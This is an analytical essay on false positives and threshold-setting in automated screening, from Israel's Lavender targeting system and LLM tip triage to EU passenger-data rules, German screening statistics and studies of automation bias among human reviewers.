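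A precision of 90% is high for a screening system, but one wrong flag in ten is a lot if flagged people are bombed, and the figure may be too favourable. An agency has to check flagged people against other information to measure its error rate, so the rate is only as reliable as that information. Rehak described the labelled cases as confirmed militants, but Human Rights Watch described them as people whom the military suspects. If the military labelled some people as militants on weak grounds, the model would learn to flag others like them, and a checker who applied the same standard would count those flags as correct. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group, and the error rate they quoted depends on whether those cases count as errors.

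War also changes the behaviour that the model learned from. In a 2021 book about a similar machine, Unit 8200's commander listed frequent changes of phone or address among his examples of suspicious behaviour. Human Rights Watch pointed out that people in a war zone often change their phones in an emergency. A habit that was unusual in peacetime would then be common among civilians, and false positives would rise even if the software stayed the same.

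One of the officers, identified as B., said most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that had changed hands. If a target had given his phone to "his son, his older brother, or just a random man", the army would bomb that person at home with his family, according to testimony quoted by Common Dreams. The system scored a phone and the army attacked whoever was carrying it, so these are wrong-person errors even though the score was a judgement about behaviour. Checking that the person was male would catch a phone the target had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his son or brother.

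One officer spending 20 seconds on each target could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that a human signature on a strike means very little at that speed.

In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using AI to pick out militants or to "predict whether a person is a terrorist". It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

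The two accounts partly overlap. A database that combines many sources could also hold a score for each person, and officers in the first weeks of the war may not have carried out the independent examination that the rules require. But the army's denial that it makes predictions is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, and a separate NZ Herald report also says Lavender gives a percentage score for how likely someone is to belong to a militant group. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) noted that the army did not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

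A film released in September 2026 includes further anonymous testimony from 24 Israeli military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* (2024) observed that nobody can fully verify the reported claims, including the 10% figure, unless the army opens its systems to outsiders.

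### Language models as readers of personal files

Since 2025, agencies have also been using large language models to sort what people say or write, as ICE does with the tips it receives. The FBI reported 50 uses of AI in the Justice Department's 2025 inventory, up from 19 a year earlier, according to Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn't keeping up*. Many of these uses involve transcribing, translating, summarising or sorting material for investigators. The FBI says that AI produces leads and does not decide anything.

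A language model has already learned from a vast amount of general text, so staff can write an instruction such as "mark any tip that describes a threat to life" and start at once, without the known cases that SKYNET needed. Because the model doesn't learn from known couriers, it can't overfit to them. But the agency still needs known cases to measure how often the model is wrong, and it may never collect any because it can start without them. The instruction also defines the target, so a small change in its wording may change who gets flagged.

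A model that reads text can also make errors that a numerical model can't. Suppose a tip says that a neighbour's brother was once arrested for assault, but the model's summary says that the neighbour was. An officer who reads only the summary will not notice, because the false sentence is as fluent as a true one and people tend to trust a computer's output (automation bias). If the summary goes into a file that another system later scores, that system will treat the arrest as one of the neighbour's features.

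Much less public information is available about the accuracy of these tools than about their purpose. Critics told Biometric Update that the Justice Department should do more than label a tool "summarization" or "data triage" and should disclose what testing it did and the error rates under the FBI's own conditions. The Federal Reserve study of name matching did publish error rates for language models, but only for comparing the names and addresses of organisations, which is much easier than judging whether a stranger's message describes a real threat.

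US federal rules require agencies to document safeguards for AI uses they class as "high-impact", and to stop any use that doesn't comply. The deadline was early April 2026. As it approached, an outside analysis found that the FBI had not completed the required steps for any of its deployed high-impact uses. The bureau classes only nine of its 50 AI uses as high-impact, so the rules don't require the same safeguards for the other 41.

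## Setting the threshold when both errors do harm

Name matching, face recognition and statistical scoring all need a threshold, and some errors remain wherever an agency sets it. Tests of the software can show how many errors of each kind to expect at a given setting, but the right setting also depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

### The break-even probability

Suppose an agency can estimate the probability p that a particular person is a target. Let C_FP be the harm done by a false positive and C_FN the harm done by a false negative. Harm of any kind counts, including an officer's wasted hour, a missed flight or a death.

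If the agency flags the person, it does harm when the person turns out to be harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it passes the person, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice when the second figure is larger than the first, which happens when

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If missing a target is 99 times as bad as flagging a harmless person, the agency should flag anyone with more than a 1% chance of being a target. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. It rises above 50% when the false positive is the worse error, as in a criminal trial. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which under this rule means convicting only when the probability of guilt is above about 91%. *Mathematically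 optimal decisions in forensic age assessment* sets out a similar rule for deciding whether to classify someone as an adult.

The harm an error does depends on what the agency does next, so the same evidence can justify one action and not another. *Measuring and Controlling Bias for Some Bayesian Inferences* gives the example of a rare trait shared by a culprit and a number of innocent people. The chance that any one of them is guilty may be too low for a conviction, but if the trait were a sign of a deadly infection, the same chance would justify quarantine. In screening, a 1% chance may be enough for a second look at someone's file but far too low for an arrest. An agency therefore needs a separate threshold for each action.

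The formula also assumes that flagging a target always prevents the harm. In practice an officer may question the right person, find nothing and let them go. If v is the chance that a flag prevents the harm, the agency should flag when

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + v × C_FN)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive but only one correct flag in ten prevents any harm, the probability threshold for flagging someone rises from 1% to about 9%.

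The same reasoning applies to a whole system. The system that screened 10 million people correctly flagged 90 and wrongly flagged about 10,000, so it does more good than harm only if a miss is more than about 111 times as bad as a false positive (10,000 ÷ 90). If only one correct flag in ten prevents the harm, a miss has to be more than about 1,111 times as bad.

Whether 111 false positives for every target found is too many depends on what happens to the people flagged. If an officer reads each file for ten minutes and the traveller never knows, the checks take less than 19 hours, which is worthwhile to prevent almost any serious crime. If the police jail each person for a week, innocent people spend a total of more than two years in jail for every target found.

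Setting the threshold this way requires a real probability, and few systems provide one. A name-matching score of 95 measures how alike two names are, not how likely they are to belong to the same person. A model that reports 95% "confidence" may be badly wrong about rare targets if its developers tested it on data in which those targets were much more common. In Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions*, two researchers at the University of Virginia warn that police treat such estimates as certainties.

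### Why the average misleads

The figure of 111 is an average over every flag, but people just above the threshold are less likely to be targets than people far above it. An agency deciding whether to lower its threshold should look only at the flags this would add.

The National Physical Laboratory's results for live face recognition show the difference. The table applies them to an invented crowd of 1,000,000 people who are not on the watchlist and 100 who are. The last column is approximate because the laboratory's percentages are rounded.

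| Threshold | Listed people found | False positives | False positives per person found | Extra false positives per extra person found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 87 | 50 | 0.6 | |
| 55 | 89 | 175 | 2 | 60 |
| 50 | 92 | 530 | 6 | 120 |
| 45 | 94 | 1,200 | 13 | 340 |

Suppose the police decide that finding one more listed person is worth 100 false positives. A threshold of 45 produces an average of only 13 false positives per listed person found, but the last two people found added about 340 each, so by their own standard the police should stop at 55. A supplier who quotes only the average makes a loose threshold look better than it is.

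### When staff can check only so many flags

Many agencies set the threshold so that the system produces about as many flags as their staff can handle, without ever working out a cost ratio.

Setting the threshold by how many flags staff can check can be a sensible shortcut. Suppose that in the 10-million example staff can check 1,000 flags a year, and that the 1,000 highest-scoring flags include 70 of the 90 flagged targets. If the agency raises the threshold until only those 1,000 remain, staff will reach 70 targets. If it keeps the threshold low to avoid missing targets, the system will produce about 10,090 flags. Staff who check 1,000 of them in order of arrival will reach about nine targets and leave the other 81 flagged but unchecked. The agency will then have found about 9% of all targets, even though the system's sensitivity is 90%.

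Sorting the flags by score avoids most of this loss, but a system that uses fixed yes-or-no rules, as US Customs and Border Protection's does for travellers, gives staff no score to sort by. The other common response is to check each flag faster. If the number of flags rises tenfold, the same staff have a tenth of the time for each, and a hurried check is more likely to clear a real target or uphold a mistaken flag.

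An agency that lets staff numbers set the threshold is also making an implicit decision about how to weigh the harm from each error. Suppose its break-even probability, above which a flagged person is worth checking, is 0.5%. If the first person staff have no time to check has a 1% chance of being a target, the agency should hire more people. If the last person they do check has a 0.1% chance, some of their time would be better spent on something else. Quotas for each office can also treat people with the same score differently. Chicago's police planned to list a fixed number of people from each district, so a person whose score was too low for the list in a violent district could have been listed in a quiet one.

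### Spreading checks by the square root of the risk

A threshold divides people into those who get a check and those who don't. Some checks work differently, such as extra searches at airports, where staff pick people at random as they pass and may pick the same person again next month. In 2009 William Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, worked out that the best way to share out such checks is in proportion to the square root of each person's probability of being the target. In an example from Scientific American's *Face Value*, someone nine times as likely as the average traveller to be a terrorist would get three times as many checks.

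Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, derive the average number of checks needed to find a target. Suppose exactly one of N people is the target, and staff always recognise the target when they check them. Person i has a probability p_i of being the target and receives a share q_i of the checks. If person i is the target, staff will need 1 ÷ q_i checks on average to find them. The overall average is therefore the sum of p_i ÷ q_i over everyone.

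With purely random checks, every q_i is 1 ÷ N and the sum is N. If staff check people in proportion to their risk, every p_i ÷ q_i equals 1 and the sum is again N, so this kind of profiling is no faster than picking people at random. The sum is smallest when q_i is proportional to the square root of p_i.

If one of 1,000 travellers is the target, and 100 of them are each nine times as likely to be the target as any of the other 900, there is a 50% chance that the target is among those 100.

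| How staff choose whom to check | Average checks if the target is one of the 100 | Average checks if the target is one of the 900 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 200 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 400 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Down a list, highest risk first, nobody twice | 50 | 550 | 300 |

Checking people in proportion to their risk finds a target in the smaller group quickly, but it wastes so much time rechecking the other 99 people in that group that a target in the larger group takes almost twice as long to find. Press gives this explanation in a summary that Schneier (2010) quotes in *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling*.

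The last row of the table shows how much the result depends on the repeated checks. If staff can put people in order and remember whom they have cleared, they should start with the highest risk and work down. In Hoogstrate and Klaassen's example, staff have a tip that a fugitive will board a particular plane, and they can call the passengers forward one at a time. Hoogstrate and Klaassen follow Press in calling such methods "authoritarian", because people usually have to be made to line up in order of suspicion.

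Press's result also changes if staff can make only a limited number of checks. According to Hoogstrate and Klaassen, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng argued that the goal should then be to minimise the chance that the target gets through. Suppose the 1,000 travellers pass once and staff can check 100 of them. Checking the 100 high-risk travellers would catch the target half the time, compared with about 17% for square-root sampling and 10% for uniform random checks. The square-root result applies to repeated random checks, so it does not prove that profiling fails in general. Even for repeated checks, it requires accurate probabilities for everyone, which no agency has for rare threats.

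Press himself opposed profiling. He told Scientific American that the square-root method involves so little profiling that it may not be worth the social cost, and that he thought it wasn't.

Under the model, the right chance of a check on each trip depends on a person's total share of the checks, so staff should check frequent flyers less often per trip because they pass the checkpoint more often. If two people are equally likely to be the target and one flies four times as often, she should face a quarter of the other's chance of being checked on each flight. Systems that count suspicious matches tend to do the opposite, because frequent flyers have more matches by coincidence.

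### Attackers whom somebody had already noticed

The strongest argument for low thresholds is that some attackers were already in the files. Salman Abedi killed 22 people with a bomb at Manchester Arena on 22 May 2017. Britain's domestic intelligence agency, MI5, had opened a record on him as a "subject of interest" in March 2014 and closed it four months later, because he had little contact with the people the agency was investigating. Saunders (2023), who chaired the public inquiry, found that decision reasonable in its last report, *Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume 3*.

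By November 2021 MI5 had more than 40,000 closed subjects of interest, against about 3,000 in active investigations. It could not keep investigating them all, so it ran an automated process, code-named CLEMATIS, over the closed records to find people who deserved another look. Abedi's circumstances met one of the preset triggers, and on 3 March 2017 MI5 identified him along with a "significant number" of other closed subjects. (Jersey Evening Post's *Final report from public inquiry into Manchester Arena bombing to be published* (2023) has "small number".) Staff arranged a meeting for 31 May to consider whether to refer him to the next stage, but he attacked nine days before it.

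Saunders concluded that this was not a missed opportunity, even though the flag seems to have been correct and to have waited too long in a queue. The process used only information that investigators had already seen, and the next stage would have offered no more than a "fresh pair of eyes". He still thought the flag showed that this kind of analysis was useful, and urged MI5 to invest in it.

Saunders found that the real missed opportunity came in the months before the attack, when MI5 received two pieces of intelligence about Abedi and an officer who saw the possible importance of the second took too long to report it. A prompt report might have led MI5 to treat Abedi's return from Libya on 18 May very seriously and to follow him to the car where he kept the explosive. Saunders concluded that there was a realistic possibility this would have prevented the attack, but he could not say it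 was probable. He also considered whether police could have put Abedi off by stopping him at the airport, but the inquiry's expert thought the chance of that was "pretty low". On that estimate, v in the cost rule was small even for a man days away from an attack.

Saunders did find one threshold that was too high. MI5 looked for particular warning signs before investigating anyone who had returned from Libya, since there were legitimate reasons to go there. He called this risky because a 2010 government assessment had warned about radicalisation among young Libyans in Manchester. But he did not want MI5 to investigate every returnee, and warned that an "assume the worst" approach would draw limited staff away from where they could do the most good. One officer told the inquiry that the team covering Manchester was "struggling to cope" in 2017, but Saunders did not find that a staff shortage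 caused a missed opportunity in any key decision about Abedi.

Cases like this can mislead as evidence because the investigation starts with the attacker and works back to the file, whereas an agency screening its records has to start with all the files. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a yearly review flags 1% of 40,000 closed subjects, that one of the 400 is planning an attack, and that a one-day check has a one-in-ten chance of stopping it. The agency would spend 4,000 working days, or about a year's work for 18 officers, per attack prevented. Most people would think that worthwhile if an attack could kill 22. If the check were an arrest, the agency would arrest 3,990 harmless people per attack prevented.

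Technology companies now face the same choice. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account, whose messages described violent scenarios, about eight months earlier. Staff reviewed and banned the account but did not tell the police. The Republic reported that OpenAI's threshold for referring a user was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police named her.

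O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government 16 days after the shooting. She explained that the company had loosened its criteria in the preceding months because someone planning violence may never tell a chatbot the target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, it would refer the account to police.

That is easy to say about one account whose owner went on to kill, but it is harder to know how many other accounts meet the looser test. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Police forces can easily handle 200 cases a quarter from a service with hundreds of millions of users. But without earlier figures, or any account of what the police found, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 200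 people were dangerous.

OpenAI also plans to use a milder measure at a much lower threshold, by withholding practical details about weapons from teenagers even when they show no sign of violent intent. Under the cost rule, this is easier to defend than a low threshold for calling the police, because the only harm to a harmless teenager is not getting an answer.

### Who chooses the ratio

Misses bring lawsuits and public inquiries. British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company would not give the province the chat records. A harmless person whom the police visit because of a chatbot conversation may never learn the reason for the visit. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has a strong reason to lower it, because they are blamed for misses while false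 positives mostly harm other people.

Vendors or agencies often set alert thresholds "quietly", according to researchers writing in Route Fifty, although the setting determines when the police act. They contrast this with medicine, where developers calibrate tests according to the relative harm of each error, and with the courts, whose standards of proof are public. British police chiefs raised the threshold for face searches to reduce bias, but reversed the decision because forces complained about losing leads.

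European law on passenger data doesn't settle where to set the threshold. It calls for criteria that keep the number of innocent people wrongly identified "to a minimum", but the minimum is zero, which an agency can reach only by flagging almost nobody. According to *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, member states don't have to report their false positive or false negative rates, so outsiders can't check how the authorities have interpreted the phrase.

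A legislature would be a better body than a supplier or the agency that uses the flags to decide how many false positives to accept per correct flag. It could set separate limits for reading a file, stopping a traveller and making an arrest. The agency's technical staff would then find the thresholds that meet those limits and publish the results. Publishing the limits and results would not reveal what the system looks for.

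### What Finnish adults would accept

Legislators might also ask the public how many false positives they would accept in passenger screening. The same paper reports what seems to be the first attempt to measure this. A market research company surveyed 1,550 Finnish adults in April 2023, with the sample weighted to represent the country. About half answered questions about air travel and the rest about ferries.

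Each respondent read a story in which a computer screened 200 passengers. It flagged between one and 30 innocent people and between zero and four criminals, with the numbers varying at random. The police examined the personal data of everyone flagged but stopped only the criminals, and the innocent passengers travelled without knowing their data had been examined. Respondents then chose between two statements. One put finding criminals first, even if it meant more false alarms, and the other put innocent passengers' privacy first, even if it meant fewer alerts about criminals.

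The researchers turned each answer into a range. Someone who saw ten false alarms and chose security would presumably accept more than ten, and someone who chose privacy would want fewer. A statistical model combined the ranges into an estimate of the false positive rate that people find acceptable.

| | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air travel | 14.7% | 11.4% | 12.9% |
| Sea travel | 12.5% | 9.7% | 11.1% |

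The paper's introduction gives rates of 14.7% for air travel and 9.7% for sea travel, but the first is for women travelling by air and the second for men travelling by sea. Among all passengers, the air and sea rates differ by less than two percentage points. At 12.9%, the system in the 10-million example would flag about 1.3 million harmless people instead of 10,000. The researchers estimated that a rate like this would require about 140,000 manual checks a day on flights into and out of the EU. At ten minutes each, those checks would occupy about 2,900 people full time.

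The researchers doubted that the result would hold elsewhere. Finns have unusually high trust in their police, and only 2.1% of respondents described themselves as belonging to an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland. The researchers also suspected that respondents thought of false alarms as something that happens to other people.

The number of criminals in the survey's story made no detectable difference to the answers. Anyone weighing one error against the other should accept more false alarms to catch four criminals than to catch none, so respondents were probably expressing a general attitude to security. No respondent was shown more than 30 false alarms, and the estimates run from 19 to 29, so they depend heavily on the model's assumptions about people who would accept more than 30. The story also described the mildest possible harm, a secret check of a person's files.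 The survey is reasonable evidence that many Finns would tolerate such a check, but it can't show how many missed flights or arrests they would accept.

### Whether innocent people's rights can be traded

The cost rule adds up gains and losses across people, and some critics reject that step. They argue that a harmless traveller whom the police detain to protect strangers has not agreed to be detained, and that the strangers' benefit, however large, doesn't make the detention any less of a wrong to the traveller.

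*Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* describes the problem in forensic science. When most suspects are guilty, examiners who accept weaker matches can increase the total benefit by convicting more guilty people, but each innocent suspect then faces a far greater risk of wrongful conviction. If only the total benefit counts, it may be worth "sacrificing the interests of a few innocents". The Manchester bomb killed 22 people, so a simple count of lives would let the police kill up to 21 harmless people for each such attack they prevented, which almost nobody would accept.

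The sum also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A system that flags 10,000 harmless people once each has the same total as one that flags 500 harmless people 20 times each. The second is much harder to justify to the people it flags, especially if they share a religion or a neighbourhood.

An absolute ban on harming innocent people for the sake of public security would rule out screening completely, because every system flags some harmless people. Most travellers put up with a bag search even though they know they are carrying nothing dangerous. Under European law, public security can justify limits on privacy if they are proportionate. But proportionality is hard to judge without an estimate of how many harmless people the system will flag.

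The two approaches can work together if the cost rule applies only within limits set by rights. The law already does something like this when it requires reasonable suspicion for a police stop and stronger evidence for an arrest, however serious the crime. A legislature could likewise set a minimum probability for each action against a flagged person, however much harm the action was expected to prevent. The system in the 10-million example has a precision of 0.9%, so under such limits officers might be allowed to read the 10,090 flagged files but not to detain anyone on a flag alone.

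## Checking flags by hand before anyone acts

An officer who reads the 10,090 flagged files in the 10-million example is doing a second screening of a much smaller group. Like the software, the officer can clear a real target or confirm a harmless person as a target. Governments often defend a system whose flags are mostly false by pointing to this check, so the officer's error rates matter as much as the software's.

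### What a second check can do

The system in the example flags 90 of the 100 targets and about 10,000 harmless people. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the targets they see and 5% of everyone else. They would confirm 81 targets and about 500 harmless people, raising precision from 0.9% to 14%. They would also clear nine targets that the software had flagged.

The table shows how much depends on the share of harmless people whom reviewers confirm.

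| What reviewers confirm | Targets passed on | Harmless people passed on | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 90% of targets, 90% of others | 81 | 9,000 | 0.9% |
| 90% of targets, 50% of others | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| 90% of targets, 5% of others | 81 | 500 | 14% |
| 90% of targets, 1% of others | 81 | 100 | 45% |

In the second row, reviewers reject one flag in ten but cannot tell targets from anyone else. Their records would show about 1,000 rejections, which looks diligent, but precision does not change and the agency loses nine targets.

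Keeping wrong confirmations to 5% is hard. A reviewer might well confirm only 5% of harmless people picked at random, but the software flags people because they resemble a target on the evidence it has, and a reviewer who looks at the same evidence will see the same resemblance. If a booking and a warrant share a name and a year of birth, rereading them cannot distinguish the wanted man from a namesake born in the same year. A photograph or a place of birth might quickly do so.

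The calculation assumes that the two checks make errors independently, but in most real reviews the errors are partly dependent. Suppose the files on 2,000 of the 10,000 harmless people flagged contain nothing beyond the data that led to the flag, and reviewers confirm all of those flags along with 5% of the other 8,000. They then pass on 2,400 harmless people instead of 500, and precision is about 3%.

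A third check also needs fresh evidence. A senior officer who has it, and who makes errors at the same rates, would leave 73 targets and 25 harmless people flagged, a precision of about 74%. An officer who only reads the first reviewer's conclusion and agrees with it does not make the flag more reliable. Three people at the FBI wrongly agreed that Brandon Mayfield had left the Madrid fingerprint after judging the same blurred print.

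### Germany's air passengers, stage by stage

Few governments publish what happens to flags after a computer issues them. Germany's does, because opposition MPs repeatedly ask for the information. The 2025 figures come from the Bundesregierung's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), a federal government reply to parliament, and the 2024 figures come from its *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025).

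In Germany, the unit that screens booking data is part of the Federal Criminal Police Office. The police and customs write the patterns it screens for. Staff check every match and forward the ones they confirm, mostly to officers at the airport.

| Stage | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers (frequent flyers may count more than once) | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases from databases | 207,409 | 242,427 |
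| Cases from patterns | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases that staff confirmed and forwarded | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Forwardings for objects, such as documents | 67,059 | 76,204 |
| Measures against persons | 10,426 | 12,819 |
| Arrests, included in the measures | 1,525 | 1,556 |

In both 2024 and 2025, about one passenger in 720 produced a case. Staff reviewed these cases and dropped 58% of them in 2024 and 59% in 2025. In 2025 the review kept almost 147,000 cases from reaching an officer at an airport.

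The unit also seems to have time to check each flag by hand. It had 100 staff in June 2026. If each works about 1,700 hours a year and does nothing but check flags, they have about 41 minutes per case. The real figure must be lower, since the unit also received 7,120 requests to search its stored data in 2025, and some of the staff presumably manage their colleagues. But it is still far more than the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer reported spending on each of Lavender's targets.

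The cases staff drop may include correct matches, because states cannot use passenger data for every offence. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that states may use passenger data only against terrorism and serious crime with some link to air travel, and Germany has applied that test since February 2023.

The government counts a measure only when officers met the passenger and confirmed that this was the person on the alert. In 2025, officers most often carried out open checks (5,408), in which they stop and question or search someone. They also recorded the whereabouts of 2,848 people, carried out covert checks or observation on 2,549, and refused entry to 458. Some of these people had done nothing wrong, because police also list witnesses and possible victims. Officers made one arrest for every 114,000 passengers.

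Between the two years, passenger numbers rose by 15% and arrests by 2%. Open checks rose by 38% and accounted for most of the increase in measures. The government did not explain this increase. Police forces may have asked for more open checks, or officers may have met more of the people on the list.

### What the German figures leave out

The table is not enough to work out how often the reviewers were right. Subtracting the forwardings for objects from all forwarded cases leaves about 24,200 for persons in 2025, and officers took measures against 12,819 people, or about half of that. However, the subtraction may mix units, because the government counts "cases" in one place and "forwardings" in another, and staff may forward up to five matches from a single case. It is also unclear what happened to the other half. Some may have been the wrong person, which would be the reviewers' mistake,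 but others may have booked a flight and stayed at home, or walked past the officers.

The 76,204 forwardings about objects make up most of the unit's output, but the government has no analysis of what officers did in response to them.

Critics dispute the patterns more than any other part of the system, and the figures show least about them. The government does not report results for databases and patterns separately. The measures it lists all rest on alerts for people the police were already looking for, so someone picked out only by a pattern would apparently not appear in them. The figures therefore don't show how many of the 4,615 pattern cases staff confirmed. There were 83 patterns in use in October 2025, up from 56 in May 2024, and one had been running since December 2021. Each produces about one case a week on average. The number of pattern cases fell by a third while the number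 of patterns grew, which could mean that the police now write narrower ones.

Figures from before 2024 are not comparable with later ones. One passenger can produce several matches, and from 2024 the government grouped these into a single case. For 2023, the Bundesregierung's *Aktueller Stand der Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland und in der Europäischen Union* (2024) reported 383,778 matches, of which staff forwarded 68,856 cases, a rejection rate of 82%. Because of the change in counting, the apparent fall to 58% in 2024 doesn't show that the software improved.

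Nobody knows how many wanted people the system missed, so its sensitivity is unknown. The system covers about 91% of passengers, and the law exempts private flights.

### The EU court's reliance on review

The European figures were worse when the Court of Justice considered the passenger data directive, after a Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law that put it into effect. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* reports that the court noted the European Commission's own finding that five out of six people flagged by the software were false matches. The court's judgment, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), treats this as a minimum for 2018 and 2019, so precision before review was at most about 17%. The Commission could only count the matches that reviewers rejected, so the true precision was lower still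 if reviewers also confirmed some wrong ones.

The court held that the system's suitability "depends essentially on the proper functioning" of the manual check, but did not find the system unfit for its purpose (CJEU press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19*, 2022). Member states must therefore give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Reviewers must also check that the automated step did not discriminate. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, adds that the court wanted reliable records of these reviews, and that the human result takes precedence over the computer's. Germany says it has since trained its staff to meet the stricter standard.

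The court also restricted the software, partly to protect the review. Passenger units may not use self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention. The court reasoned that it might be impossible to explain why such a program matched a particular person. A reviewer could then not check the reason for the match, and the passenger could not contest it in court. As worded, the restriction does not cover a model that is fitted to past data once, approved by staff and never changed afterwards, yet such a model may be just as hard to explain.

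Critics object that the court named no acceptable error rate. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complained that the court had allowed error-prone suspicion of travellers as long as somebody checks the results by hand. There is some logic to the court's position, because a passenger loses only a little privacy if a clerk clears a false match before the flight lands. The harm comes from the false matches that reviewers confirm. The justification therefore depends on how often reviewers confirm false matches, but the court asked for rules and records without asking anyone to measure this. Its reasoning would apply equally to a system that is wrong five times in six and one that is wrong 999 times in 1,000. The Finns who accepted a false positive rate of nearly 13% had read a story in which the police check caught every mistake.

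### Why people agree with the machine

Psychologists were testing how well people catch a computer's mistakes long before agencies used AI to screen people. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily, can lead a reviewer to miss something because the computer didn't flag it, or to act on a flag that other evidence contradicts.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students watch gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that told them when something needed attention, and it was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events the aid missed, while students without one noticed 97% of those events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students took it about 65% of the time, although the gauges in front of them were accurate.

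Professionals might do better than students in a laboratory, who have little at stake and no training. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays, each shown with a suggestion they believed came from an AI. The researchers had chosen the suggestions, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

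| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the best group got more than half of these cases wrong. Grading an X-ray on a scale is harder than saying yes or no to a match, so these error rates do not apply directly to checking flags. But if reviewers confirmed 54% of the false positives in the 10-million example, precision after review would be about 1.5%.

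Checking faces is closer to what police and border staff do. White and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a task from an Australian passport office, where software lists the most similar faces in its database and a person decides whether any of them is the applicant. Participants were wrong on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, while specially trained examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate. Some of the errors come from the difficulty of the task, because the reviewer sees the most confusable faces out of millions, which is another example of the problem of shared evidence.

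Knowing the earlier answer also changes people's judgments. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked several hundred volunteers to rate how alike pairs of faces were. Some first read that a computer or another person had judged the pair to be the same or different. Reading this did not change how well they told matching pairs from non-matching ones, but it shifted their ratings by about one step on the scale. It made no difference whether the earlier judgment came from a computer or a person.

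That last result suggests that "automation bias" may be the wrong name for some of this. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, that compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert and found no extra deference to the algorithm. People may defer to whatever conclusion they see first. If so, replacing the computer's score with a colleague's note will not help, and an agency would do better to let reviewers reach their own view before showing them either.

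Reviewers can also reject correct flags, because they get used to saying no when almost every flag is false. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. Correct flags are about that rare when precision is 0.9%. If reviewers missed 30% of the flagged targets, they would forward 63 instead of 81.

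These experiments used small groups and artificial tasks, and none observed officers reviewing real flags. They give good reason to doubt that a human check removes 95% of false positives unless someone has measured it.

### Face searches by British police

British police have had a written rule against this kind of deference for years. For searches of custody photographs, the official guidance, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), describes a check by a trained operator and then by the investigating officer. A match is intelligence, a lead that police must back up with other evidence before acting on it.

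The government relied on this rule when it learned that the software returned more wrong candidates for Black and Asian people. In its *Summary*, the Home Office says it is confident that existing training and working practices "protect the public from the identified bias". It also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to look into the matter.

According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's account, the inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators "didn't know" that the results were intelligence and not evidence, or that they had to make further enquiries before acting. Some did not always look for enough corroboration. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match, which led to what the inspectors called "inappropriate investigative action". Staff also searched with blurred photographs and pictures showing several faces. The inspectors warned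 that police could identify or arrest the wrong person.

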